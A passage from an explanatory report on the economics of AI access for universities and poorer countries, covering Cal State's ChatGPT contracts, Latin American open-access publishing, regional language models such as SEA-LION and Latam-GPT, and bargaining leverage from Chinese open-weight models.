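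Cal State's contracts suggest how much a larger purchase can lower the price per user. Cal State paid about $1.9 million to cover 40,000 users for the first half of 2025, then $15 million to cover 500,000 for a year, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. The yearly price per user fell from about $95 to $30. The current contract costs $19 to $24 per person, and Cal State can cancel it each year with notice. Prices were falling across the industry at the same time, so the increase in users explains only part of the drop.

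Kenya has slightly more university students than the 675,000 users in Cal State's contract, so it may not need partners to qualify for a volume discount. A country with 30,000 students has more to gain from joining a group. Even large countries could share work that each would otherwise repeat. For example, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could pay for one set of Swahili test questions and use one standard contract with rules on data and notice.

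A group of countries could copy EIFL's method by agreeing a price and terms that each member may accept or refuse. Members would not have to pool their budgets or choose the same provider, which would make the group easier to form. But the group would have less bargaining power, because the provider wouldn't know how many members would sign.

### How Latin America publishes for free

Latin America built the largest alternative to commercial journals. In 1997, São Paulo's public research foundation and a regional health library centre in the same city started SciELO, an online platform whose journals are free to read. It has since spread across the region and to Spain, Portugal and South Africa. The Autonomous University of the State of Mexico has run another platform, Redalyc, since the early 2000s. Redalyc now admits only journals that charge neither readers nor authors.

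Public money pays for both platforms. Universities and scholarly societies produce most of the journals, often with editors who do the work as part of their academic jobs. The model is cheap partly because many of the articles could be published with an editor's time, without setting up a new company. But journals are vulnerable when a government cuts research funding or a university stops giving an editor time for the work. Some SciELO journals charge authors a fee to fill the gap.

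Many Latin American researchers still send their best work to journals outside the region. Universities and research agencies often reward articles in journals that Web of Science or Scopus covers, especially journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal. Web of Science added a SciELO index in 2014, but kept it separate from the collection whose journals receive impact factors. Many regional journals also publish in Spanish or Portuguese, which fewer researchers elsewhere can read and cite.

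Governments can change these rewards, with mixed results. South Africa pays universities a subsidy for each article in an accredited journal, and its list includes SciELO's South African collection, so an author there can choose a free local journal without losing the university its subsidy. But accredited lists can also include predatory journals, which take authors' fees but do little or no real peer review. Strydom and colleagues describe a study that found 728 South African articles in five such journals. At an estimated 100,000 rand an article, the government might have paid about 70 million rand in subsidies for them.

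A regional AI model wouldn't face this obstacle, because nobody's promotion depends on using ChatGPT. But it would have to be good enough to attract users, and a funding rule cannot make it so. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask, before paying for a public model, whether people will choose it over a commercial one.

### Regional language models

Most regional projects take an existing open-weight model and continue training it on text in local languages, because training a new model costs far more. Lu and colleagues report that adapting Meta's Llama 3 into a 70-billion-parameter version of Singapore's SEA-LION took about 76,000 GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $152,000. Switzerland's Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took nearly 80 times as many hours. Neither figure includes salaries or the work of collecting text.

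| Model | Led from | Starting point | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | Singapore | Llama, Gemma and later Qwen | Southeast Asian languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese |
| Latam-GPT | Chile | Llama 3.1 | Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous languages planned |
| Sunflower | Uganda | Qwen 3 | 31 Ugandan languages |
| InkubaLM | South Africa | New, with 0.4 billion parameters | Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu |
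| Sarvam-1 | India | New, with 2 billion parameters | Ten Indian languages |

Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with partners across the region and a reported budget of about $550,000, much of it from the development bank CAF. That budget is less than half of UC's yearly fee to OpenAI, but it doesn't include the text and staff time that partner institutions contributed.

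Local models can do well at the tasks their developers choose. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, reported that its Sunflower model understood most of Uganda's languages better than any other model when it was released in 2025. Sarvam's developers reported that their model used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian languages, compared with 4 to 8 for other multilingual models. These results come from the developers' own tests, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. A small model may also translate Luganda well but fail at the mathematics or programming that university students want help with.

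Testing is a separate problem. SEA-LION's developers found no good test questions for Lao or Khmer and had to write their own, which took speakers of those languages many hours.

Several governments also share computing power. India's national AI programme offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of about ₹65 (around 75 cents) an hour. At that rate, developers of a project the size of the SEA-LION adaptation would pay about $57,000 for computing, and the government would cover the rest. Chile plans to train later versions of Latam-GPT on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá.

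There is far less evidence about who uses these models. Some serve as a base for other products. Two Indonesian companies, for example, built their Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION. Few projects regularly publish figures on active users, so it is hard to tell whether the models have reduced anyone's dependence on a commercial provider.

### What poorer countries can bargain with

A poorer country's spending gives it little power over an AI provider. Kenya's $14 million would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. No large provider would change its general pricing to keep a customer of that size.

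The number of users is worth more. HapaKenya cites a 2025 survey in which 42.1% of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT, the highest share of any country surveyed. Students who learn with one assistant may later pay for it or recommend it at work. But most of the ChatGPT users chose it themselves, and the ministry can't take them away from OpenAI. It can invite several providers to compete for something narrower, such as a place in teacher training or the chance to give every student a login.

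Some governments already deal with rival suppliers. The United Arab Emirates belongs to OpenAI's programme, and in September 2026 its AI office and Google announced free subscriptions for university students, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Lu and colleagues describe how Vietnam is building its own AI system with both the American company Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei. The Emirates are rich and Vietnam has a large economy, so suppliers may be less eager to deal with a small, poor country.

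Chinese open-weight models are an alternative that doesn't depend on anyone's eagerness. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, slightly more than American developers. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. That estimate includes people who use DeepSeek's free app, which gives a government no more control than ChatGPT does.

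Regional developers provide clearer evidence that Chinese models are a practical substitute. Sunflower uses Alibaba's Qwen, and SEA-LION added a version based on Qwen in late 2025 after building earlier ones on American models. Both teams could use Qwen without negotiating with Alibaba.

A ministry can use such a model to work out the most it should pay for a commercial licence. Suppose all of Kenya's students were light users, each using 150,000 tokens a month. The cheapest DeepSeek V3.1 host that passed the mathematics test described earlier charged $0.63 per million tokens, so their tokens would cost about $0.8 million a year. If software, support and staff added $2 million, the service would cost about $4 per student. A provider that asks for $20 should be able to show what the other $16 buys, such as a better model, higher limits or a product that students find easier to use.

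This fallback has weaknesses too. Heavy users would increase the cost, and an outside host could still raise its price or fail. Chinese models may avoid or distort subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even when a university runs the models itself. A government might also come under diplomatic pressure over its choice of supplier.

No published contract shows that a poorer country has obtained a lower price from an American provider by threatening to use a Chinese model. The closest evidence comes from India, where Perplexity, Google and OpenAI began giving away subscriptions within about four months of each other in 2025. The timing suggests companies will pay to win users in a large market, but all three are American, and they made the offers to individuals rather than to a government that had bargained for them.
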